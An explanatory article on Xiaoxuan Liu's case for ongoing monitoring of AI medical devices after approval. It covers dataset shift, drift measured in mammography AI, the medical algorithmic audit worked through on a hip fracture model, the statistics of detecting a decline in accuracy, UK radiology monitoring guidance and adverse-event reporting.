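# Xiaoxuan Liu on monitoring medical AI after approval

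## Why Liu says approval is not enough

Xiaoxuan (Xiao) Liu is a clinician scientist who works on how to test medical AI and keep it safe once doctors rely on it. Much of her work concerns AI medical devices, meaning AI software that regulators treat as a medical device, such as a program that reads mammograms for signs of cancer. Liu argues that someone has to keep checking such a device for errors as long as hospitals use it, because the manufacturer's tests before approval cannot show how it will behave in each hospital that later buys it.

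Liu trained as an eye doctor. The University of Birmingham's *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD* lists a medical degree in 2015, a PhD from 2017 to 2021 on measuring inflammation inside the eye from scans, and a post as senior clinician scientist in AI and digital health from 2020. It also lists work as an ophthalmology doctor in the NHS and as a health scientist at Apple. According to the BMJ's *Xiao Liu*, she co-led SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, guidelines on what researchers should report about trials of medical AI, and major journals and regulators have adopted them.

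By 2025 Liu had moved to Microsoft AI, where she is now Principal Scientist and Health Research Lead. Her Birmingham post is now honorary. She co-wrote *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a diagnostic system that the company built. She therefore works for a developer of medical AI while sitting on the board of the AI Airlock, a testing scheme run by the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The argument below dates from 2022, when she declared no competing interests. In a 2026 podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Beyond the Hype*, she said that seeing product development from inside industry had changed how she understands implementation.

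### What approval establishes

Before selling an AI medical device, a manufacturer has to show that it is safe and effective enough for a stated purpose. In the US, the manufacturer applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the EU, to one of about 40 Notified Bodies. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe the evidence in radiology as mostly retrospective. The manufacturer runs the software on stored scans and compares its output with the verified diagnosis or outcome. The FDA sets a minimum score for some product types but not for many others, and the EU rules set none.

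Approval also applies more to a claimed use than to the algorithm itself. Hillis and colleagues cite Annalise.ai's chest X-ray software, which detects 124 findings in its EU version, but the FDA had cleared the same algorithm for five.

Most of the evidence consists of a few numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. A doctor can't work out from these two numbers alone how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested as well as on the device.

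Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer has a legal duty, called post-market surveillance, to collect data on its safety and performance and act on them. This is separate from local monitoring, in which a hospital checks the devices it uses. Hillis and colleagues found that post-market surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, and that for the most part nobody had systematically assessed whether radiology devices stay accurate. Surveillance might therefore miss a device that runs without malfunctioning but gives slightly worse answers each year.

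### The argument of the 2022 paper

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, proposed a structured search for errors and their causes. Their argument for it starts from the fact that a deep-learning model picks up whatever patterns in its training data predict the right label, and its developers have little control over which patterns those are. Some patterns are accidental, such as surgeons' ink on the skin around a suspicious mole, which can predict skin cancer quite well. A model that has learned to detect ink will score well on test images that contain it but do poorly on unmarked moles.

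Liu and colleagues therefore define an algorithmic error broadly. It includes inaccurate outputs, and also correct outputs that the model reached in a clearly flawed way, because such flaws indicate a high risk of later mistakes. They call errors that recur under particular conditions a failure mode.

They add that the software's mistakes differ in kind from human ones. Between 60% and 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, in which the reader misses a subtle finding, does not search the whole image, or stops looking after finding one abnormality. Software processes the whole image but makes other mistakes, sometimes bizarre ones, such as missing a fracture that is extremely obvious to a person. So a trial that finds the AI and radiologists equally accurate does not show that they make mistakes on the same patients, or that the consequences are equally bad. Safeguards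 designed around human errors will also probably catch fewer of the software's.

The device is then used on cases that were not in its test data. Liu and colleagues expect a model to work well within the range of its training data and to become less predictable the further a new case lies outside it. But with something as complex as a medical scan, it is hard to tell which cases are outside that range, and differences too subtle for a person to notice can cause a catastrophic failure.

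A good overall result can hide poor performance in a subgroup, which Liu and colleagues call hidden stratification. One of their examples is a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. They report its accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC, where 1 means that the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays showing a chest drain, and 0.77 on those without one. Because a chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, the model was less accurate for the patients who could have benefited from a warning than for those whom doctors had already diagnosed.

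Subgroups like this are easy to miss because hospitals may not record the feature that defines them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), a simulation study, found that performance dropped considerably among patients with other illnesses and on images of only adequate quality. According to the paper, clinical validation may not routinely assess either attribute, and checks during deployment are even less likely to.

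Errors can therefore persist until someone looks for them. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often do not collect the ground truth for each case in live use, so there may be nothing to compare the output with. The University of Birmingham's *AI in health* (2022), which announced the paper, described the danger as errors going undetected until they harm a patient. Alastair Denniston, a senior author, contrasted AI that is "safe on average" with AI that is safe for everyone.

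If the premises hold, the conclusion follows fairly easily. But the premises don't establish how often a device passes its tests and then fails unnoticed. *The medical algorithmic audit* is a viewpoint article built on well-chosen examples, which show only that this can happen.

### How data shift, and how a fixed model drifts

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Liu and colleagues list five types, drawing on *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020). Castro and colleagues distinguish the image (X), the label or diagnosis the model should predict (Y) and the patient's real anatomy (Z), which the image measures imperfectly. In these terms, each shift is a change in one probability. The examples for prevalence and manifestation are illustrations, and the others follow cases that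 Castro and colleagues discuss.

| Shift | What changes | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The anatomy of the people scanned, P(Z) | The training scans come mostly from younger men; the clinic scans older men, whose prostates differ in size and appearance |
| Annotation | The label that a given image would receive, P(Y given X) | Senior radiologists labelled the training scans; another centre uses trainees or a different grading scale |
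| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | A model built on patients referred with symptoms moves to the screening of healthy people |
| Manifestation | How the disease shows itself in the body, P(Z given Y) | A model trained on advanced tumours meets small, early ones |
| Acquisition | How the equipment turns anatomy into an image, P(X given Z) | The training scans come from a 3-tesla research MRI machine; the clinic has 1.5-tesla machines |

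The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Population shift alone can be fairly harmless, because if the training data covered the full range of the new patients, a well-fitted model should still work on them. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to annotation shift other than relabelling or recalibrating the labels, and manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about what has changed. Shifts also combine. In the prostate example, where younger men had the sharper scans, a model might learn that image quality predicts cancer, which is the same problem as in the ink example.

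Real datasets can differ widely. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) sorted the differences between three sources of breast images into the same five types. In the test set from Duke University, where the model originated, 36 of 78 masses were malignant. In the Emory University set, the patients were younger and 27 of 103 masses were malignant. In a third dataset, 447 of 449 were malignant.

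Prevalence is the shift whose effect is easiest to calculate. The formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a hypothetical device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are right. If prevalence falls to 2% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the device flags 18 of 20 sick patients and 98 of 980 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value drops from 50% to about 15.5% (18 of 116). A department that only counted alarms might think things were improving, because the total would have fallen from 180 to 116.

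The device itself didn't change in that example either. Most current radiology models are what Hillis and colleagues call "frozen", meaning they don't keep learning after release. A frozen model always uses the same rule to turn an image into a score, but its accuracy also depends on the patients and scanners, which keep changing. The resulting change in a deployed device's accuracy over time is called performance drift.

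Two other problems look similar to ward staff but are not dataset shift. The first is how staff use the device. They may come to accept its output without checking it (automation bias), or use it on patients for whom its maker never intended it, and care can then get worse even though the model and the scans haven't changed. The second is that the software itself changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes that makers of commercial mammography AI update their software regularly. Test results from an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

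### Drift measured in breast screening

The clearest measured case comes from north-east Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI medical device already approved for sale in Europe, on the mammograms of 55,916 women who had attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each case a score, and a threshold determines whether the woman should be recalled for more tests. At the maker's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

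The maker calculated a new threshold for the site, which revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the mammography machines, at a different date on each. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software, and nobody had altered Mia. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed low, at 3.8% to 6.9% before and 2.5% to 7.9% after. Setting a separate threshold for each software version brought Mia's overall recall rate down to 13.0%.

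This is acquisition shift acting on a frozen model, with human readers of the same screening population as a comparison. It is also a retrospective study, so no woman's care depended on Mia's output. (Ben Glocker, Liu's co-author, worked part-time for Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, as Liu and colleagues declared in 2022.)

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography AI on stored images from 115,973 women. They then installed it at 12 screening sites in London, where it read 9,266 cases as they came in, without affecting care. The 2023 deployment used a threshold set on data from 2016. At one screening service the AI recalled 11.3% of women, against 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3%, against 5.3%. After about two weeks the team reset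 the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

This result is useful to Liu's case because the AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the new. The AI could still rank suspicious mammograms above normal ones just as well, but the cut-off no longer suited the new data. Nobody could have seen that from the kind of headline accuracy figure that manufacturers submit for approval. The prospective part was small, with 73 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues did not design it to test differences in accuracy. They also describe large swings from week to week, which make real drift hard to tell from noise. Still, a team led from Google Research, a developer, recommended continuous monitoring.

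*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) shows how many opportunities there are for equipment changes to cause drift. It covers 498 UK mammography systems, with data collected between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software, and X-ray doses on the Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting. A manufacturer could hardly have tested its product on every combination. But the audit did not measure how these differences affect an AI's accuracy, so it does not show how much drift there is.

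### Drugs, scanners and human readers

Liu and colleagues argue that AI devices raise a problem that drugs do not, even though hospitals already manage drugs that work better in some patients than in others, and scanners that vary. They point out that a drug is chemically the same for every patient who takes it, and the variation lies in the patients' responses. An AI device is sensitive to small variations in its input by design, since that is how it makes predictions about individuals, and it lacks the clinical knowledge to tell whether a variation comes from disease or from the scanner.

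That is a fair distinction, but the sceptic's premise is weaker than the answer implies, because drugs are monitored after approval. Hillis and colleagues point to trials that continue after approval and to Sentinel, the FDA's system for collecting evidence from everyday care. Such work has uncovered many safety problems and led to the withdrawal of some drugs. Liu and colleagues themselves note that medical scanners often come with round-the-clock service and support plans. The comparison therefore supports more monitoring of AI than it now gets.

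It is harder to justify holding software to a stricter rule than radiologists, whose accuracy hospitals seldom check. Liu and colleagues concede that although national screening programmes in the UK monitor the people who grade images for diabetic eye disease and breast cancer, nobody routinely does this for most other clinical tasks. They propose measuring the humans as well, which would show where AI adds something and should also raise the standard of ordinary care.

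The changes that disrupt software can also affect people. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), by William Lotter and colleagues, compared radiologists with 11 AI models across seven features of how mammograms are taken, including the machine version and the compression force. The features affected both, as AuntMinnie reported in *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. In Scotland the human reader barely reacted to an upgrade that roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, but that is one upgrade and one product. A hospital that wants to know whether a new machine hurt the performance of its software or its radiologists more needs figures for both, and for most tasks it has never collected them for its radiologists.

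## How the medical algorithmic audit works

The medical algorithmic audit is a procedure for finding the mistakes an AI medical device makes, tracing their causes and deciding what to do about them. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a framework for technology companies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the original, in which a company's employees check a product before launch against the company's own ethical principles. They produce documents at each of five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Liu and colleagues kept the stages but replaced company principles with patient safety and fair care. They also wanted hospitals to use the method, including on devices already in service. A hospital usually can't change a device's software, but it can change how its staff use the device and on which patients.

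The framework's worked example is a model that looks for hip fractures on X-rays from emergency departments. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide and a senior author of the framework, did the audit. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Liu was not an author of that paper. In ordinary testing on 400 hip X-rays, half of them showing a fracture, the model scored a higher AUC than five radiologists (0.994 against 0.969). No hospital was using the model yet, so the example shows how to audit a model before a clinical trial, but not how well the method works on a device in routine use.

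### What counts as an error

Liu and colleagues define algorithmic errors broadly as inaccurate outputs, including those that fall short of the device's expected performance and those that could cause harm if staff notice them too late or not at all. An error may happen only once, but the errors in a failure mode recur, often with similar consequences.

The audit counts some correct answers as errors, when the model clearly reached them by a flawed route, which is more debatable. But with the model that detects surgeons' ink, an auditor who counted only wrong answers might not notice the problem until the model misjudged an unmarked mole.

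Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its output. Auditors often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that these maps have known failings. In their study, the maps often failed to highlight a fracture line on the outer edge of the bone even when the model had correctly found the fracture. The model may have relied on the wrong evidence, or the maps may not have accurately shown what it relied on. A paper in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), recommends such tools for auditing a model but not for justifying a decision about one patient.

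The hip fracture study counted only wrong answers in its error rate. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can test this better by removing the suspected cue and seeing whether the output changes than by using a saliency map. For example, the auditor could compare the model's outputs on photographs of the same moles with and without ink.

### Scoping, mapping and artifact collection

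Scoping establishes what the device is for. The developer must state an intended use, and the hospital must check that its plans match. The hospital also defines the intended impact, which may differ between hospitals that buy the same product. For the hip fracture model, the intended use was to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, after which staff would admit the patient under the orthopaedic team. The intended impacts included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. At this stage the auditor also lists any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.

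In the mapping stage, the auditor finds the people and data the audit needs and then looks for risks. This uses a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis, in which the auditor maps a process step by step and works out what could fail at each step and what would follow. Liu and colleagues want two such maps, one of the AI system and one of the clinical task around it. The second map matters because a fracture the AI misses does more harm if the patient goes home based on its answer than if a radiologist reads the X-ray an hour later.

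The auditor then gives each risk a risk priority number, which combines up to three scores:

- severity, or how bad the consequences would be
- occurrence, or how often the failure is likely to happen
- detection, or how well existing checks would catch it before it did harm

In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death, and extreme loss of trust). Occurrence ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Oakden-Rayner left out the detection score because the existing workflow would not easily have caught most of the risks, so nearly all would have scored the same.

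Liu and colleagues insist that this number does not measure safety and that nobody should set a cut-off for an acceptable one. If an auditor multiplies the two scores, as engineers commonly do, a failure that could kill a patient but happens at most twice a year gets the same number (4 × 1 = 4) as a harmless failure that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). The scores are also subjective, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They use the number only to decide which risks to examine first and to give later audits a baseline. The baseline requires a written scale that the next auditor can apply in the same way.

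"Artifacts" are the materials the auditor needs: the datasets or descriptions of them, the model, and earlier test results. Liu and colleagues give the complete training data a low priority because a model can make almost no errors on that data and still do badly in use. A description of who was in the data is more useful because it can reveal groups with few people in it. They also accept that companies will rarely share their code. An auditor can learn most of what matters by submitting new cases and checking the model's outputs, and Liu and colleagues want developers to give hospitals a way to do this.

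Oakden-Rayner had much better access than that. She had co-written the paper that introduced the model, and she had the model, the test images, the saliency maps and the design documents. A hospital auditing a commercial product would have less to work with, but it would be more independent. Raji and colleagues warn that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing.

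### Testing the hip fracture model

Liu and colleagues recommend three kinds of test. In exploratory error analysis, an expert reviews every known error and looks for features the cases share. In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately in each group. Some groups are defined by standard patient data such as age and sex. Others are defined using knowledge of the task, and somebody often has to label those by hand. For example, the pneumothorax model's weakness on patients without a chest drain showed up only after someone thought to separate the X-rays that way.

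The third kind, adversarial testing, means deliberately giving the model difficult or altered inputs. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector that could be misled by the left and right markers on chest X-rays and by the position of the patient's shoulders. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not list adversarial testing among their methods.

The planned subgroup tests of the hip fracture model found nothing alarming. Its AUC was slightly lower in patients over 80, but so was the radiologists'. It did slightly worse than the radiologists on the subtlest fractures (0.964 against 0.982), though there were only nine such fractures.

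The exploratory analysis was more productive. The model had made ten errors in 400 X-rays (2.5%), missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. Looking through the errors, Oakden-Rayner noticed several patients with abnormal bones or joints, caused for example by Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. She went back through all 400 X-rays to label every such case and found six. The model had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50%. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would find obvious, but the team could not tell from a single error whether it belonged to a failure mode.

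In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said that only the audit had detected these risks. That seems right for the abnormal bones and the displaced fracture, but the study's most serious practical problem came from a more conventional test on 81 X-rays from Stanford University. The AUC remained high at 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the team judged would make the model clinically unusable there. The team could restore sensitivity only by lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. A hospital with time for only one check might do better to run the device on its own past cases than to start with a full audit.

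### Responding to what the audit finds

In the reflection stage, the auditor compares the results with the intended use and impact, decides which risks are tolerable, and plans the next audit. Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the threshold, or rewrite the instructions for use. Large changes may need new approval.

A hospital's mildest option is to keep the device and add human checks, either for every patient or only for the groups where the device performs poorly. It can also remove the cause of an error, for example by standardising where radiographers place markers on an X-ray, or stop using the device for certain patients. For the hip fracture model, the audit recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips and, if these proved to be a failure mode, changing the intended use to exclude such patients. Excluding patients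 works only if staff can recognise them before the AI analyses the scan. Liu and colleagues also worry that it could create a two-tier service in which the excluded groups get worse care.

The last resort is to withdraw the device. Because sudden removal can also harm patients, Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider agreeing in advance on a hard stop threshold, a minimum level of performance below which they immediately take the device out of use. Staff then don't have to argue during a problem about what counts as unacceptable. The threshold also requires a reliable measurement of performance, which is often the hardest thing to get.

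### Too few cases to be sure

To measure accuracy, a hospital needs the ground truth, meaning the verified diagnosis or outcome. For the hip fracture study, the team checked X-ray reports, later CT and MRI scans, surgical records and death records, with at least six months of follow-up. Few hospitals could do that every month for every device. Liu and colleagues suggest falling back on weaker evidence, such as staff feedback and registers of adverse events, provided the auditor is clear about its limits.

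Even with perfect ground truth, a single hospital may have too few cases to detect a decline quickly. If a device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital that sees 100 patients with the disease a year, the device would typically find 20 of 25 in one quarter. But a device still at 90% would find 20 or fewer about 10% of the time by chance. Over a full year, the chance that an unchanged device would find 80 or fewer out of 100 is only about 0.2%. By then the hospital could be confident that sensitivity had fallen, but the device would have missed about ten more patients than it would have at 90%.

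If the same hospital used a hard stop and withdrew the device whenever its measured quarterly sensitivity was below 85%, it would withdraw a good device in about 24% of quarters. It could wait for more data or combine its figures with those of other hospitals, but waiting would expose more patients to a possibly faulty device, and combining could hide a problem at only one site.

Subgroups make the problem worse. With three errors in six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hip fracture model's error rate in abnormal bones runs from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner also found the group by looking at the errors, which tends to make its error rate look too high. She and her colleagues reply that the exercise is meant to discover possible problems, not to prove them statistically. That is a good reason to use the audit to search for problems, but it doesn't justify excluding patients because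 of six X-rays. Liu and colleagues say that auditors should confirm such findings in a larger sample. If abnormal hips were as rare elsewhere as in this test set, auditors would have to go through about 6,700 X-rays to find 100 of them.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Some AI medical devices predict a future event so that doctors can prevent it. If the doctors succeed, the records show a warning but no event, which looks the same as a false alarm. The hip fracture model doesn't have this problem, because any fracture is already there when the X-ray is taken.

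Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how badly this can mislead. Using a published prediction model based on patients' health records, they simulated what would happen if doctors treated more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than chance, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on this figure might scrap a device because it was preventing harm.

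They propose correcting for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the device prevented and adding them back. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. The device flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80.

| Measure | In the hospital's records | With the 60 prevented cases added back |
|---|---|---|
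| Sensitivity | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Positive predictive value | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The hospital can't see the 60 directly. To estimate them, Ansari and colleagues multiply the treatment's effect by the share of patients who receive it after the device arrives, then subtract the same product for the period before it arrived. In simulations of a million patients, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely followed the true values.

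But the researchers had written the rules of the simulation themselves. A real hospital would need a good estimate of how well the treatment works, undistorted by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can fully test for. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient, and assumes the device influences doctors only through its alerts. A simpler alternative is to hide the output for a random group of patients, which gives clean data but becomes hard to defend ethically once doctors rely on the device. Liu was not an author of this paper.

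### Monitoring in UK radiology departments

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) gives UK hospitals practical instructions for local monitoring. Liu was not in the group that wrote it. A department should list its AI devices and their software versions, decide what to monitor, collect data and act on problems. Since October 2024, regulations have required such a list for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The College wants departments to monitor each device's accuracy, how staff use it and whether it processes the right scans.

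The College's model audit concerns pneumothorax. The device first runs in "shadow mode", in which clinicians can't see its output, so it can't influence the reports it is compared with. Reviewers then check the cases where the AI and the report disagree, and the department repeats the audit once the device is live. The College suggests, as an example, that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a closer look.

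This takes much less work than establishing the truth for every patient, but it can't detect errors that the AI and the radiologist share. If both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the case as a correct negative, so the device's sensitivity looks better than it is. A simpler version, in which staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged, can't find any of the cases it missed. The Royal College of Radiologists points out that an imperfect comparison can still reveal a change over time if the department makes it the same way each time.

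The College adds three case studies. One is the Scottish mammography upgrade, which it describes as if it had happened in a live service, although the study was retrospective. In another, a department updated its software for measuring lung nodules, noticed discrepancies soon afterwards and compared the results on scans that both versions had analysed. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, but it needed no ground truth. A department could run the same comparison before switching to a new version and find such differences before they affected patients.

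In the third case, which is hypothetical, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans up the reporting queue, but the device isn't meant for children. A radiographer sees a bleed on a child's scan and says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it, and the report comes hours late. Mapping the clinical task, as Liu and colleagues recommend, might reveal this problem, which an audit of the device's accuracy in adults would miss.

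In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to automate monitoring without ground truth. Liu was not an author, and the team included staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. They ran two commercial chest X-ray devices on stored images at two NHS trusts, with 898 images at one and 564 at the other. The platform tracked whether the images looked unusual, whether each device reported a finding more or less often than expected for the patients' age and sex, and how often human readers accepted the AI's output.

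At the first trust it flagged 78 unusual images, and the team attributed about 90% of them to real problems such as poor positioning. It also signalled changes in three findings for one device and one for the other. Some of these changes may be false alarms, because the team ran many checks, each with about a 5% chance of a false signal. At the second trust the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them, so there are no results for images or outputs.

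Experienced radiographers at the first trust accepted the AI's output about as often after three months as at the start. Among trainee radiologists at the second, acceptance rose from roughly 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the team's statistical model. The trainees may have grown complacent, or learned when the AI was right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without the ground truth.

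The study shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring, but the team never compared the signals with the patients' real diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the monitoring would catch a dangerous fall in accuracy. A device could also keep flagging the same proportion of patients while increasingly flagging the wrong ones.

All of these methods become harder if no radiologist reads the scan, because there is no human report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting AI report normal X-rays by itself, which UK rules currently prohibit. Nash and colleagues, who did not include Liu, suggest that radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. The sample would have to be large. If the AI wrongly cleared one X-ray in 1,000, radiologists who checked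 500 would find no mistakes about 61% of the time.

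## What incident reports can and cannot show

An incident report begins when someone notices that something has gone wrong and tells the manufacturer or a regulator, whereas the checks described so far begin when a hospital decides to measure a device's performance. Reports can come from any hospital and don't require ground truth, but they contain only what people noticed and chose to report.

Four terms are easy to confuse here:

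| Term | Meaning | Example with a fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic error | An inaccurate output, or a correct one reached by a clearly flawed route | The software labels a broken hip as normal |
| Near miss | An error that could have harmed a patient, but that a person or another safeguard caught | A radiologist spots the fracture before the patient leaves |
| Adverse event | Harm, or an incident that could have led to harm, linked to the use of a device | The patient goes home, the bone shifts and she needs a bigger operation |
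| Recall | Action to correct a product or remove it from use | The manufacturer replaces the faulty version |

Under this broad definition, a near miss is also an adverse event. A product can be recalled without anyone being hurt. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains that the lowest of the FDA's three recall classes is for products unlikely to cause any injury. The rough equivalent of a recall in the UK and EU is a field safety corrective action.

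### How a missed fracture drops out of the record

Suppose an elderly woman comes to an emergency department at night after a fall. The AI marks her hip X-ray as normal, and a junior doctor sends her home.

The hospital may never find out. If another hospital diagnoses the fracture a week later, its doctors may assume she fell again or not think to tell the first hospital.

If the first hospital finds out, staff may attribute the mistake to the doctor, who made the decision. Even someone who checks the software's output may see no malfunction, because a device with 95% sensitivity is expected to miss one fracture in 20. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, points out that someone may notice a problem only by combining many cases and comparing the results with the advertised accuracy.

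A doctor who does suspect the software still has to report it. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, note that staff often don't know how to report a problem with a medical device, and that failing to report is common. A report that reaches the regulator may still be hard to find. If the database doesn't mark the device as AI, a researcher has to know the product's name already or read the reports by hand.

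Because these losses multiply, a few ordinary lapses can hide most of the harm. In a made-up example, if staff discovered half of the harmful misses, linked half of those to the software and reported a fifth of the ones they linked, the regulator would hear about 5% of all harmful misses.

### Why Liu wants near misses reported

Suppose a radiologist reads the same X-ray within the hour and stops the woman from leaving, so nobody is hurt. Liu and colleagues still want the hospital to report the error, even if staff reasonably think the system worked, because other hospitals that use the device may not have the same safeguard. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night could get the same wrong answer and act on it. Liu and colleagues consider reporting especially important when an error contradicts the manufacturer's claims about what the device is for.

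The argument is more convincing for failure modes than for isolated errors. If a hospital saw 1,000 hip fractures a year, a device with 95% sensitivity would miss about 50, and 50 separate reports would give the regulator little information that the manufacturer hadn't already declared. Liu and colleagues don't specify a threshold for reporting. A hospital could report patterns and surprising errors, such as a badly displaced fracture that the software classified as normal, and count the expected misses in its own audit.

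### Two reviews without published results

Liu co-wrote the protocols for two systematic reviews of errors and harms from AI medical devices. The first, by Kale, Dattani and colleagues, covers adverse events in regulators' records in the US, Australia and the UK. They planned to count the reported events, assess their severity, and compare the numbers by country, device type and risk class. They also planned to check how complete the reports were and how much clinical evidence each device had.

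For the US, the team planned to look up devices on the FDA's list of AI products in MAUDE, the agency's public database of device incidents. The Australian database has no search term for AI, so they would search for "software" and sort the results by hand. For the UK, they would use field safety notices, in which manufacturers describe how they are correcting a problem. Manufacturers issue these notices only after deciding to act, so UK and US totals wouldn't be comparable. Two reviewers would independently extract the UK and Australian data, and Liu or Denniston would settle disagreements.

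In the database protocol, the team predicts that reporting will be poor, particularly for indirect harms, such as those from a treatment decision based on a wrong output. They made this prediction before extracting the data, so it isn't a finding.

The second protocol, *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024), covers randomised trials that compare an AI device with care without AI. A trial has a known number of patients and a control group, so it can yield a rate of harm and show whether that rate is higher with the AI. The team searched three research databases and two trial registries, screened 11,913 papers and selected 423 for full reading. They planned to record errors and harms, and whether the trial's authors had looked for subgroups in which the device performed poorly. They also planned to check whether wrong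 outputs led to wrong actions, such as giving a patient a drug that the software had wrongly suggested.

According to the trial protocol, a trial that reports no errors may still have had some, because trial authors often don't follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. In a separate review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, only two of the 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and those two relied mainly on patient-reported side effects or questionnaires. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians overrode the AI.

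Kale and colleagues expected to submit the database review by the end of 2024 and to finish analysing the trials that July. Neither completed review appears to have come out by late November 2026. The journal lists ten works that cite the database protocol, and neither review is among them. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases*, describe the database review as work their group has carried out, but they cite only the protocol. They also name the EU as the third jurisdiction, whereas in the protocol it is the UK. So neither review has a published count, or a final author list that would show whether Liu is still involved.

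### What the American reports contain

The available figures come mostly from MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined its reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the system is inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. According to StarFish Medical, they found that most of the reports came from just two devices and had nothing to do with the AI. The overall total is therefore of little use for judging the other devices.

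A narrower count gave a similar result. The FDA cleared 691 AI devices between September 1995 and July 2023. By November 2024, MAUDE held 489 reports that matched their clearance numbers, covering only 36 devices (5.2%). The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Matching by clearance number probably misses some incidents, because many reports don't include the number. The 5.2% is also a share of devices, so it doesn't show how many patients the devices harmed or helped.

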